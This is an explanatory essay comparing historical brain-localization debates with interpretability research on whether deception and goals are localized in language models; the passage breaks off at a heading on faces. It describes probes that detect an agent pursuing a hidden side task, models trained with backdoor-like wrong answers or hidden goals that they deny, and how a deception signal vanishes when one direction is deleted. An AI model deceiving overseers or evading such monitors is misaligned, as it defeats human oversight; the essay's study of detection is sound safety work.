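# Whether Deception and Goals Are Localized or Distributed Inside AI Models

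## What "localized" and "distributed" mean in a brain and in a language model

Functional localization is the claim that a particular, bounded part of a system carries out a given function. The opposing view is that the function is distributed, meaning that many parts carry it out together and no small set of them is enough to explain it. Anatomists and neuroscientists have argued for two centuries over which view is right about the brain. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, now ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model's lies or goals were located in one identifiable part of the network, developers could watch, remove or rewrite that part, and some AI safety plans assume that they can.

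The extreme case of localization in neuroscience is the hypothetical "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the field has largely abandoned this idea. On the view that replaced it, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents a concept, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. But a single cell is only one place where a function might be located, and a language model has several others.

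### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

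Each layer uses two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the list for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the text. Feed-forward blocks then process each token's list separately.

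An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes one token, and a neuron is a single entry in that list. Weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, much as the strengths of connections between brain cells outlast any one thought. Activations change with every token. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, computed by multiplying each neuron's value by its own coefficient and adding the results. Because this gives one number, a direction is a single dimension even if it involves every neuron in the layer.

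### Four tools and their counterparts in brain research

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as lying, from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, consists of a direction and a threshold. Keller and Eisenmann call it "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which uses a scan to decode what a person's brain represents. A probe can read every neuron in a model, whereas the smallest unit of a scan typically covers 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

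A high score shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With a good enough instrument, someone could work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Ablation removes or silences a component to see what stops working, much as a brain lesion does. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson (2026) damaged language models, matched their errors to those of stroke patients, and used the errors to predict where a patient's brain damage would lie. The predictions beat chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions. Similar errors can come from different mechanisms, and the study does not establish whether that happened here.

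Ablating a neuron by setting its activation to zero can give misleading results. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero. Later layers may therefore receive inputs they never received in training, and performance may drop even if the neuron didn't matter. Even an ablation that avoids this problem shows only that a part is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

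Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, rather than with an unnatural zero. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved French value. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps to produce the answer. Repeating this over many components can uncover a circuit, a set of components whose connections carry out an identified computation. A circuit generally makes up no more than 5% of the model, according to Hanna and colleagues, and it must still do the task when everything outside it is ablated. Researchers who study human brains have no method this exact and depend on accidental damage and coarse magnetic stimulation.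 Optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, gives finer control, but only in animals.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and corresponds to brain stimulation. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built a direction for Paris by averaging the activations on sentences about the city and subtracting the average for neutral text. They then replaced each activation *h* with *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*d*, where *d* is the direction scaled to length one, ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and *c* sets the strength. This shifted a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent.

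### Where a property can be localized

In the plainest sense, a property is "localized" if a few neurons or attention heads carry it. Some behaviours do seem to be localized in this way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces some to small groups of neurons, but adds that failing to find such a group proves little, since there may have been too few prompts or the grouping method may have split neurons that work together. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) gives a more general reason to take single neurons seriously. Rotating the activations keeps all their information but mixes the neurons. For the linguistic, perceptual and emotional features in that study, a readout could concentrate on a small subset of the model's own neurons more strongly than it could on a subset of the axes produced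 by any of the random rotations.

A property can also be localized in weights. Researchers look for this by learning a mask that sets as many weights as possible to zero while the model keeps the ability being studied. A property localized in a few weights may still involve many neurons. For example, one neuron in a feed-forward block has an outgoing weight to every entry of the residual stream, so editing that neuron's few thousand outgoing weights, out of billions in the model, can change every entry.

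Deception can also be localized in one direction of activation space, which is what a linear probe looks for, or in time. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a deceptive plan may appear at one identifiable step of it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which an AI agent, on instructions, pursued a hidden side task alongside its official one. The score of a probe crossed its alarm threshold at the step where the side task began. This locates the event in time, but the probe reads several layers and many tokens at once, so its score doesn't show where in the network the event took place.

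In experiments, a concept can be localized in one of these senses but not in another. Wu and colleagues picked out the neurons most selective for a concept and activated them one at a time. The output got worse and the concept did not appear, although a direction across the whole population did steer the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that takes images as well as text. A set of 256 "fear" neurons was necessary for recognizing emotions. But when the same model assessed buildings for hazards, intervening on those neurons changed its recall for the "Red" class (the share of "Red" buildings it identified) by only 0.027, while adding a distributed fear direction changed it by 0.486. The recognition test alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong place for fear's effect on the hazard decision.

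Whether a function looks localized depends as much on the measure as on the method. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks were about linguistic form, such as grammar, and half were about uses of language, such as reasoning. The circuits for the form tasks shared few components even with one another, so no single "language region" appeared. But a circuit for one form task performed the other form tasks better than it performed the reasoning-like tasks, so the models had something closer to a language region when measured by shared ability.

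### A worked example with 4,096 neurons

A property can be spread over many neurons and still occupy one direction. For example, suppose that a layer has 4,096 neurons and that each neuron's average value rises by 0.05 standard deviations when the model lies. Suppose also that the rest of each neuron's variation, the noise, follows a bell curve and is independent across neurons.

When two bell curves of equal width have centres *d* standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the equal-width case of a formula in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*. For one neuron, *d* is 0.05 and the AUROC is about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

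If we add up all 4,096 values, the shifts total 4,096 × 0.05 = 204.8. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, to 64. The two cases therefore lie 204.8 / 64 = 3.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Since every neuron carries the same signal and the same noise, no other direction does better than the one with equal coefficients.

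| What the detector can use | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| All 4,096 neurons, best direction | 3.20 | 0.99 |
| After deleting 41 neurons (1%) | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| After deleting half | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| After deleting nine in ten | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| After deleting the one direction | 0 | 0.50 |

Deleting the direction means subtracting each activation's component along it. The other 4,095 dimensions stay the same, but no detector can then tell lying from honesty, because the whole difference between them lay along that direction. If a researcher deleted neurons instead, detection would decline slowly, depending on how many neurons were deleted and not on which ones. The psychologist Karl Lashley called this pattern in the brain mass action. The property is therefore perfectly localized in one direction even though it is about as distributed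 over neurons as it could be.

In a second layer, one neuron shifts by 3.2 standard deviations and the rest do not shift at all. The best probe again has an AUROC of 0.99. Deleting that neuron removes the whole signal, whereas deleting any 41 others has no effect on it. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to tell the two layers apart.

The example generously assumes that the neurons' noise is independent. If the noise of every pair of neurons had a correlation of just 0.01, the separation along the best direction would fall from 3.2 to 0.49 and the AUROC to 0.64, because shared noise does not cancel in the sum. Half the neurons would then do as well as all of them, to two decimal places. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* found that correlated noise in the visual cortex of mice makes information grow more slowly than the number of neurons. It predicted that tens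 of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, hold 95% of the information about a moving stimulus's direction, which would make the code both widely distributed and redundant.

### Superposition

Unlike the layer in the example, which represented a single property, a real layer has to represent many, and this is the main reason single neurons are hard to interpret. In an illustration from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the same neuron may fire for the name of a city, a date and a piece of computer code. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must help represent several.

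*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the superposition hypothesis in small artificial networks. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a network that discards negative values recovers the right answer. When two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works only as long as few features are active at once. This interference is much smaller with more neurons, since two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.016.

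*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger, imaginary network in which every neuron stands for one concept. Deleting a neuron from the actual network slightly damages many features and may not destroy any. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others, which would make them easier to isolate. Some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so a search for one direction can fail even when the network represents the feature compactly.

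### Deception, lying and knowing falsehood

The 4,096-neuron example works only if someone has already sorted the model's statements into lies and honest statements. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups, so what it finds depends on the definition of lying used to sort them.

The most widely accepted definition of lying, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Silence and misleading truths are not lies under this definition. For example, Mary misleads her boyfriend without lying when he asks whether she has seen her ex Valentino this week and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. Valentino has been ill, but she had a date with him the night before. A lie can also turn out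 to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there.

On the standard philosophical view, deception means intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, with or without a false statement (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention. It counts as deception any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives.

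Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood without reference to an audience, as a statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. They attribute that belief to the model if the preceding text clearly shows the opposite of the statement, if the model asserts the opposite when it is no longer under pressure to make the statement, or if its training required it to learn the opposite.

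| Case | Lie | Intentional deception | Knowing falsehood | Deception by effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary's misleading truth, if it works | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sartre's prisoner | yes | attempted only | yes | no |
| An actor's false line on stage | no | no | disputed | no |
| A stick insect's camouflage | no | no | no | yes |

Researchers would look for something different under each column. A knowing falsehood requires a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it states, and a probe might detect that mismatch. Intentional deception also requires a goal and some representation of the listener's beliefs, which could be elsewhere in the network or appear only in the written reasoning. Deception by effect requires no particular internal state. Williams and colleagues argue against loosening the definition too far, because hoping to catch deception by looking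 inside a model only makes sense if internal states are part of what deception is.

Intentional deception matters most for oversight and is the hardest kind to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively. A dog that whines at the door to play outside may have learned a routine without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably resembles the dog, and a detector that works on it may miss intentional deception like the poker player's.

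Role-play also makes it harder to label a response as deceptive. In one test, the model plays a guard who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions in which the guard snaps to attention, then gave a false assurance. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

Hollinsworth and colleagues chose knowingly false statements because they are easier to label, but labeling them still depends on facts about the particular model. They compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given only one of them that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the same denial from the other model was true.

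## The dispute over the brain, from Gall to Lashley

According to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, scientists thought until the end of the eighteenth century that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, was a single organ involved in everything from arithmetic to walking. Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician, was one of the first to disagree. He held that the mind consists of many independent faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs*, count 26 faculties that he placed in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and one, the reproductive drive, in the cerebellum below it. In earlier versions of his list, he also placed several faculties in the brainstem.

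Gall's evidence was the shape of people's heads. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* relates that he remembered schoolmates with a good memory for words often having bulging eyes, and concluded that verbal memory was located in the frontal lobes. He supposed that a large brain organ pushes the skull outwards, so an examiner could feel or measure it. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* reports that his followers, who became known as phrenologists, located the "Organ of Amativeness" by probing the heads of recent widows and of young women they considered emotional. They chose which heads to examine based on stereotypes, and took their list of faculties from everyday words for character. Bumps on the skull are also no guide to the cortex underneath. Gall's broader idea that different parts of the cortex do different things survived the failure of this evidence, as did his guess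 that language depends on the frontal lobes.

### Flourens and the undivided cortex

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens replaced skull measurements with experiments. He cut away parts of animals' brains and compared their behaviour before and after. Ferrier, in *The Croonian Lectures on Cerebral Localisation* (1890), describes a pigeon without its cerebral hemispheres, the two halves of the cerebrum. It stands normally and flies well if thrown into the air, but then sinks back into what looks like sleep. It cannot feed itself, but it can live indefinitely if fed. Flourens concluded that the bird had lost all its senses. He reported that when he removed the hemispheres a little at a time, from the front, back, top or side, all the faculties weakened together and finally vanished together. He inferred that no faculty has its own location in the hemispheres and that the hemispheres work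 as a whole.

Other physiologists soon disputed the claim about the senses. François Longet found that pigeons without hemispheres followed a moving flame and were startled by a pistol shot. Hermann Munk, in Berlin, replied that birds that could still see must have kept some of the tissue, because his own birds went completely blind when he removed all of it. Schrader then described two pigeons that avoided obstacles and landed safely on perches, although a post-mortem found no cortex in either.

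Even if Flourens had been right about the senses, he could not have learned how the hemispheres were organized by removing both completely, because that removes every part whether or not the parts have different functions. Only his partial removals could help answer that question, and he judged those birds mostly by their general behavior, which depends on many abilities at once. Ferrier suspected that a prior belief in the indivisible mind had influenced Flourens at least as much as the experiments had.

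Ferrier's lectures also show how much the effect of removing the hemispheres depends on the animal. A bony fish without them still catches worms and rejects a piece of string of the same size, but a dogfish without them cannot find the sardines all around it. The dogfish hunts mainly by smell, and its hemispheres are devoted almost entirely to that sense. The bony fish hunts by sight, using optic lobes that the surgeon left intact. Testing whether a fish can find food therefore measures a different function in each animal.

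### Broca's patient

Flourens's view prevailed until 1861. In Paris, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had continued to defend Gall's idea about language by collecting autopsies of patients who had lost their speech. His son-in-law Ernest Auburtin now offered to give up the theory if anyone could show him one well-described case of lost speech without damage to the frontal lobes. A few days later, a dying man named Leborgne arrived on the surgeon Paul Broca's ward.

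In *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language* (1861), Broca reports that Leborgne had lived in the hospital for 21 years and answered every question with "tan, tan", adding a single oath when he lost his temper. He understood almost everything. When asked how long he had been there, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger. He could move his tongue in all directions, and for the first ten years he had no paralysis. Then his right arm weakened, and later his right leg did too.

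Broca argued that if damage to any part of the cortex could abolish speech, then speech had no specific location, and other faculties of the same kind probably had none either. If the damage always fell in one convolution (one fold of the cortex), speech was located in that fold. If it always fell in the same lobe but in different folds, the brain was probably organized by regions. At the autopsy he found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, with softened tissue extending well beyond it. He reasoned that the disease had begun where the tissue was completely gone, so he traced its origin to the frontal lobe, most likely the third convolution. A second patient, Lelong, who could say only five words, seemed to have damage in exactly the same place.

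Broca preserved both brains whole, so he could see little beneath the surface. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), scanned them with MRI. Leborgne's left hemisphere was up to 50% smaller than his right. The disease had destroyed the insula, a region folded deep inside the hemisphere, and much of the deeper tissue. Within the affected frontal fold, the worst damage was in the middle third, but the area now called "Broca's area" in textbooks is in the back third. Lelong's stroke had destroyed part of the modern Broca's area but spared its front portion.

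The scans are consistent with Broca's broad claim, since both men had damage to the left frontal lobe and neither could speak, but they undermine the narrower claim that these cases locate speech in one fold. Leborgne's disease had spread for two decades, and Broca was making a reasoned guess when he inferred its starting point from the final damage. He was also unsure which function he was locating, because he could not decide whether Leborgne had lost the memory of how to form words or the fine coordination of the muscles that form them. He complained that the greatest obstacle to localization was poor analysis of the functions, and held that they had to be analyzed before anyone searched for their organs.

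In 1874 the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. The damage may have cut fibres that only pass through the spot, or removed one contributor among several. The rest of the brain must be producing whatever the patient can still do. Leborgne, for example, could still utter his oath in anger, although he could not produce words at will. Jackson accordingly distinguished automatic utterances from speech that states something. He did not reject localization in general. Epileptic fits often spread from one body part to its neighbour, and he had inferred from this that local changes in the cortex set them off.

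### Electrical stimulation and Wernicke's connected centres

In 1870, most physiologists believed that the cerebrum did not respond to stimulation. That year, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied electric current to the exposed cortex of dogs, some awake and some anaesthetized, and saw muscles contract. A stronger current at the same point moved more muscles, so they kept the current weak and worked out how large an area produced each movement. They mapped separate spots for movements of the front and hind legs.

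*Goltz against cerebral localization* (Gamboa, 2020) identifies a gap in the argument from stimulation experiments to localized function. Experimenters observed that stimulating a spot on the cortex makes a muscle contract, and concluded that the spot's function is to contract the muscle. They assumed, without testing it, that the effects of stimulation reveal normal function. Many physiologists objected that the current might have spread to other tissue. Even if it had not, the experiment would have shown only that activity at the spot can cause a movement, not that the animal needs the spot in order to move. In fact, *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira et al., 2023) reports that dogs, cats and rats keep most of their movements after losing the entire cortex. Steering a language model has the same limitation, because it can show that activity at a site causes a behavior but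 not that the model needs the site to produce it.

Four years later the German physician Carl Wernicke proposed that language depends on several centres and the connections between them. He had studied patients who spoke fluently but used wrong or garbled words and understood little of what they heard. Their damage was in the upper part of the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Wernicke suggested that this region holds memories of how words sound, that Broca's region holds memories of the movements that produce them, and that fibres connect the two. He predicted that a patient whose connecting fibres were cut would understand speech and speak fluently but choose wrong words, because the memories of sounds could no longer guide the movements. Neurologists now call this pattern conduction aphasia and recognize it mainly by difficulty repeating what someone else has just said.

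On this account, simple functions are localized but language as a whole is not. *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* credits the idea of speech areas joined by fibres to Wernicke and the anatomist Theodor Meynert, and credits the Dejerines with demonstrating it by discovering two of the fibre tracts. Dronkers and colleagues found that one of these tracts, the superior longitudinal fasciculus, was destroyed along its entire length in Broca's patient Leborgne and damaged in his patient Lelong, so a broken connection may have contributed to both men's loss of speech. But Wernicke had no direct evidence that either centre stores memories. He had only matched symptoms to damage, so Jackson's warning applied to his centres as much as to Broca's.

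### Goltz's dog and Ferrier's monkey

Friedrich Goltz, a physiologist in Strasbourg, became the best-known German opponent of localization. From 1875 he drilled holes in dogs' skulls and washed out brain tissue with a jet of water. One of his reports covered this procedure on 51 dogs. He did not try to make the holes symmetrical and regarded the irregular damage as an advantage. He argued that if the cortex consisted of small separate centres, each dog should show different symptoms, depending on which centres the water had spared. But the dogs behaved much alike. He later switched to cutting instruments and removed whole quarters or lobes.

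Goltz accepted a deficit as evidence about the missing part of the brain only if it was permanent and appeared in every case, because an operation can disturb tissue that the surgeon never touches. He thought one case of a surviving ability was worth more than any number of losses. If an animal can still see after losing a region, that region cannot be the only seat of sight. This argument holds only if the surgeon has actually removed the region.

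Goltz and his main British opponent, David Ferrier of King's College London, met at the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Some 3,000 people attended, according to *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000). Goltz pointed out that the localizers could not agree on where the centres were or explain why animals recovered from losing them. He compared their theory to a tempting apple with a worm inside. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals* (1882), which reprints an account from *The Lancet*, records his central claim that a dog could lose most of the grey matter of its hemispheres, including the supposed motor and sensory areas, and still recover without any definite paralysis. He said such a dog could see, hear, smell, taste and feel, although all its senses were dulled and it behaved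 as if demented.

Ferrier did not dispute these observations, but he replied that structures beneath the cortex might account for what the dogs could still do, that nobody should generalize from one species, and that Goltz's method could not produce a well-defined injury. He and his colleague Gerald Yeo had destroyed small areas of monkeys' brains with an electrically heated instrument, using antiseptics to prevent inflammation. The monkeys suffered lasting paralysis or lost a particular sense, depending on the area destroyed.

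On Thursday afternoon the participants went to the physiological laboratory at King's College to see the animals. They could feel large gaps in the skull of Goltz's dog. The dog was a little clumsy but otherwise looked almost normal, and *The Lancet*'s reporter thought it did not seem demented at all. Lopes and colleagues add that it showed no fear when someone cracked a whip, and that it ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face.

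Ferrier showed two monkeys. He had destroyed the left motor area of the first in the middle of January. Its face had been paralysed for about a fortnight, and it had never regained the use of its right arm. It could lift its right leg, but the leg was still weak. When the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot saw this monkey, he exclaimed "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). The second monkey, which had lost its supposed hearing centres, did not react when someone fired percussion caps near its head.

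The two men agreed to have the dog and the paralysed monkey killed under anaesthetic and to have a committee examine their brains. On first inspection, the monkey's injury was exactly where Ferrier had said it would be, but the dog still had considerable parts of its cortex, including some that Ferrier regarded as motor centres. The committee confirmed that the dog's injuries were much less extensive than Goltz had believed. Goltz had based his argument on what the dog could still do after he removed its motor area, but he had not removed all of it.

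The full anatomical reports appeared in 1883. In *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain*, Langley complained that the woodcuts printed with the preliminary account were untrustworthy. One showed a thick mass of connective tissue as uninjured cortex, which made the damage look smaller than it was. The committee had not seen the woodcuts before publication. Even with the correction, the evidence did not support Goltz's claim, but the error shows that measuring the damage could be as difficult as measuring the behaviour.

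Most of the profession took the result as a victory for localization. It refuted Goltz's description of his dog, but not his view of dogs in general. In 1892 he reported on dogs with no cerebrum, one of which he kept alive for 18 months, and he still found evidence of the functions they should have lost. Ferrier had already answered this kind of evidence in his 1890 lectures, arguing that even if the lower parts of the brain can produce the surviving behaviour, the animal may have lost something of a higher order that the test does not detect.

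The species also really did differ. Lopes and colleagues explain that the motor cortex of monkeys and humans connects directly to the spinal nerve cells that drive the hand muscles. In most other mammals, its fibres largely avoid such cells. An injury to the "same" area therefore has different effects in a dog and in a monkey. Even monkeys recover many of their movements in time.

Ferrier operated precisely but still made the same mistake as Goltz. He had originally placed sight in the angular gyrus, a fold in front of the occipital lobes at the back of the brain. In *A Record of Experiments on the Effects of Lesion of Different Regions* (1884), Ferrier and Yeo describe burning a deep cut into each occipital lobe of a small baboon. Two hours later it was climbing about and taking things offered to it, and the next day it was catching flies. In another monkey they destroyed the surface of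 the left angular gyrus. Its right eye was blind for half an hour, then recovered within two hours. The scars in the baboon's occipital lobes were only about a centimetre across and deep, which left most of each lobe intact, so these cases are weak evidence that sight depends more on the angular gyrus than on the occipital lobes. In a later operation, Ferrier damaged both regions on both sides, and that monkey became permanently blind. Munk had meanwhile placed vision in the occipital lobes, where neuroscientists still place it.

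### Lashley's mazes

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, revived the case against localization in the 1920s by measuring both the damage and the behaviour. In the experiment described in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, he taught 19 rats the way through a maze, removed between 14% and 50% of each rat's cortex, and tested whether they still remembered the route. He looked for the part of the cortex that held the memory but could not find one. In a larger study, published in 1929, errors correlated strongly with the amount of cortex destroyed, especially in the most difficult maze, but hardly at all with the location of the damage.

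Lashley drew two principles from such results. The first, mass action, is that performance declines with the amount of tissue lost, as in the 4,096-neuron example. The second, equipotentiality, is that any remaining part of an area can carry out the whole area's function, though perhaps less efficiently. These are separate claims, since a rat with half its cortex may still run the maze, as equipotentiality predicts, but make more errors than a rat with three quarters, as mass action predicts. Lashley took this view to an extreme in a thought experiment recounted in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*. He imagined slicing off the cortex, rotating it 180 degrees and letting the severed fibres reconnect at random, and he expected little disturbance of behaviour.

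His former student Yu-Chuan Tsang later studied rats that had lost half their cortex in infancy. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* reports that he removed the tissue in four different patterns, each of which impaired the rats' field of vision. Tsang concluded that every part of the cortex has general functions as well as its own local ones. This agrees with mass action but is less extreme than Lashley's thought experiment, because it keeps some functions in particular places.

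The main objection to Lashley, made by the psychologist Walter Hunter in 1930, was that a rat uses several senses at once to find its way through a maze. A lesion anywhere in the cortex is therefore likely to remove some of the cues, and a larger lesion removes more. For example, suppose that sight, touch, smell and hearing each occupy a separate quarter of the cortex, and that losing any one of them adds ten errors. A rat that loses half its cortex then makes twenty extra errors. If partial damage to a quarter has a proportional effect, the number of errors depends only on the size of the lesion, not its location, and the experimenter would observe perfect mass action even though each sense is localized.

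Lashley had an answer to Hunter's objection. He trained blind rats in a maze and then removed their visual cortex. The operation badly damaged their memory of the maze even though they could not have been using sight, so the visual cortex must have contributed something besides vision. This weakens the simplest version of the objection, but it does not establish equipotentiality, because that other contribution could also be localized. In private notes quoted in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, Lashley admitted how little he knew about what the rats were doing. He called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" and thought psychologists were hardly closer to analysing it than to analysing how people learn calculus.

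Lashley got a more localized result when he trained rats on a simpler task, choosing the brighter of two alleys. Damage to the back of the cortex destroyed the habit, while damage elsewhere generally did not. Within that back region, the loss again depended mainly on how much tissue he removed.

### Why the two sides kept talking past each other

Many of these disagreements came from comparing experiments that asked different questions.

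| Researcher | What the test required | What was missing from the brain | What counted as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourens | A pigeon's general conduct | Slices of the hemispheres | Visible fading of behaviour |
| Broca | Producing words | Whatever disease had destroyed | Years without usable speech |
| Ferrier | Using a limb or a sense | One or a few small areas | Paralysis, blindness or deafness |
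| Goltz | Moving and sensing at all | Quarters, lobes or whole hemispheres | Only permanent losses found in every case |
| Lashley | Remembering or learning a maze | A measured share of the cortex | Number of errors |

Goltz and Ferrier could both have described their animals correctly and still disagreed, because Goltz asked whether a dog could move all its muscles after a large injury, while Ferrier asked whether a monkey could use one arm after a small injury. Hitzig and Munk thought Goltz's operations were far too crude to reveal small centres, and they refused to disregard temporary losses as he did. Ferrier's monkey had facial paralysis for a fortnight. By their standard, this could be evidence that the missing cortex had contained a centre for the face, but by Goltz's it was not, because the paralysis was temporary.

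Researchers using the same cases could map the brain differently if they used different criteria for linking a symptom to a region. In 1881 the Viennese physiologist Sigmund Exner collected reports of patients with damage to the left hemisphere. Most of those with a weak arm had damage in one region, but damage at almost any point on the hemisphere's outer surface had accompanied a weak arm in at least one patient. Exner therefore distinguished "absolute" centres, where damage always produced the symptom, from "relative" ones, where it often did. Including the relative centres expanded the arm's area from a compact region to most of the hemisphere. Ferrier rejected them as coincidence, because many patients had lost them without any weakness.

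Researchers who remove parts of a language model can run into the same problem as Lashley. To do well on a test of deception, a model may have to recall the truth, keep track of what the user believes and write a plausible falsehood. If each ability depended on its own small part of the network, damage to any of those parts would lower the score, and deception would look distributed. Researchers could check for this by testing each ability separately after every removal. Lashley's count of maze errors could not separate the rat's abilities in this way.

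## Which brain functions turned out to have a place

For much of the early twentieth century, most scientists agreed with Lashley that memory is spread widely through the brain. *A little history goes a long way* dates the change of opinion to the 1950s and gives much of the credit to Brenda Milner. She was a doctoral student at McGill University under Donald Hebb, who had trained with Lashley. Researchers have since found that some functions depend on particular places in the brain and others do not, and that for a few the answer varies with the kind of evidence.

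The best-known patient Milner studied was Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death. Drugs could not control his epilepsy, so the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could hold information in mind for only about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that he did not recognize the hospital staff or remember the way to the bathroom, yet could still learn new motor skills. Tests found nothing wrong with his perception or reasoning. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that Scoville and Milner's 1957 paper covered ten patients, and that all eight who had lost hippocampal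 tissue on both sides had a similar, severe memory deficit.

### Single and double dissociations

H.M.'s case is a single dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs one ability and spares another. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks, because the impaired ability may just be more demanding. For example, if two tasks draw on the same pool of neurons, and the first needs 80% of the pool while the second needs only 40%, a patient who loses half the pool will fail the first task and pass the second.

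If two tasks rely on the same pool of neurons, a patient with too few neurons for the easier task also has too few for the harder one. So if one patient fails only the harder task and another fails only the easier one, the tasks can't rely on a single shared pool. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation. Broca's and Wernicke's patients together show one, because each group largely kept the ability the other had lost.

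A double dissociation shows that each of two abilities depends on something the other does not, but not that either ability is located entirely at the site of the damage. Jackson's warning about severed fibres still applies, and *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* revisits H.M.'s amnesia as a possible result of cut connections between regions.

How necessary a brain region looks also depends on whether it is silenced briefly or lost permanently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region involved in zebra finch song. Silencing it briefly disrupts the song at once, but birds that lose it permanently soon recover. The brief silencing also disturbed circuits that receive signals from the region, which made the region look more necessary than it was.

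### Faces: one area or an overlapping pattern

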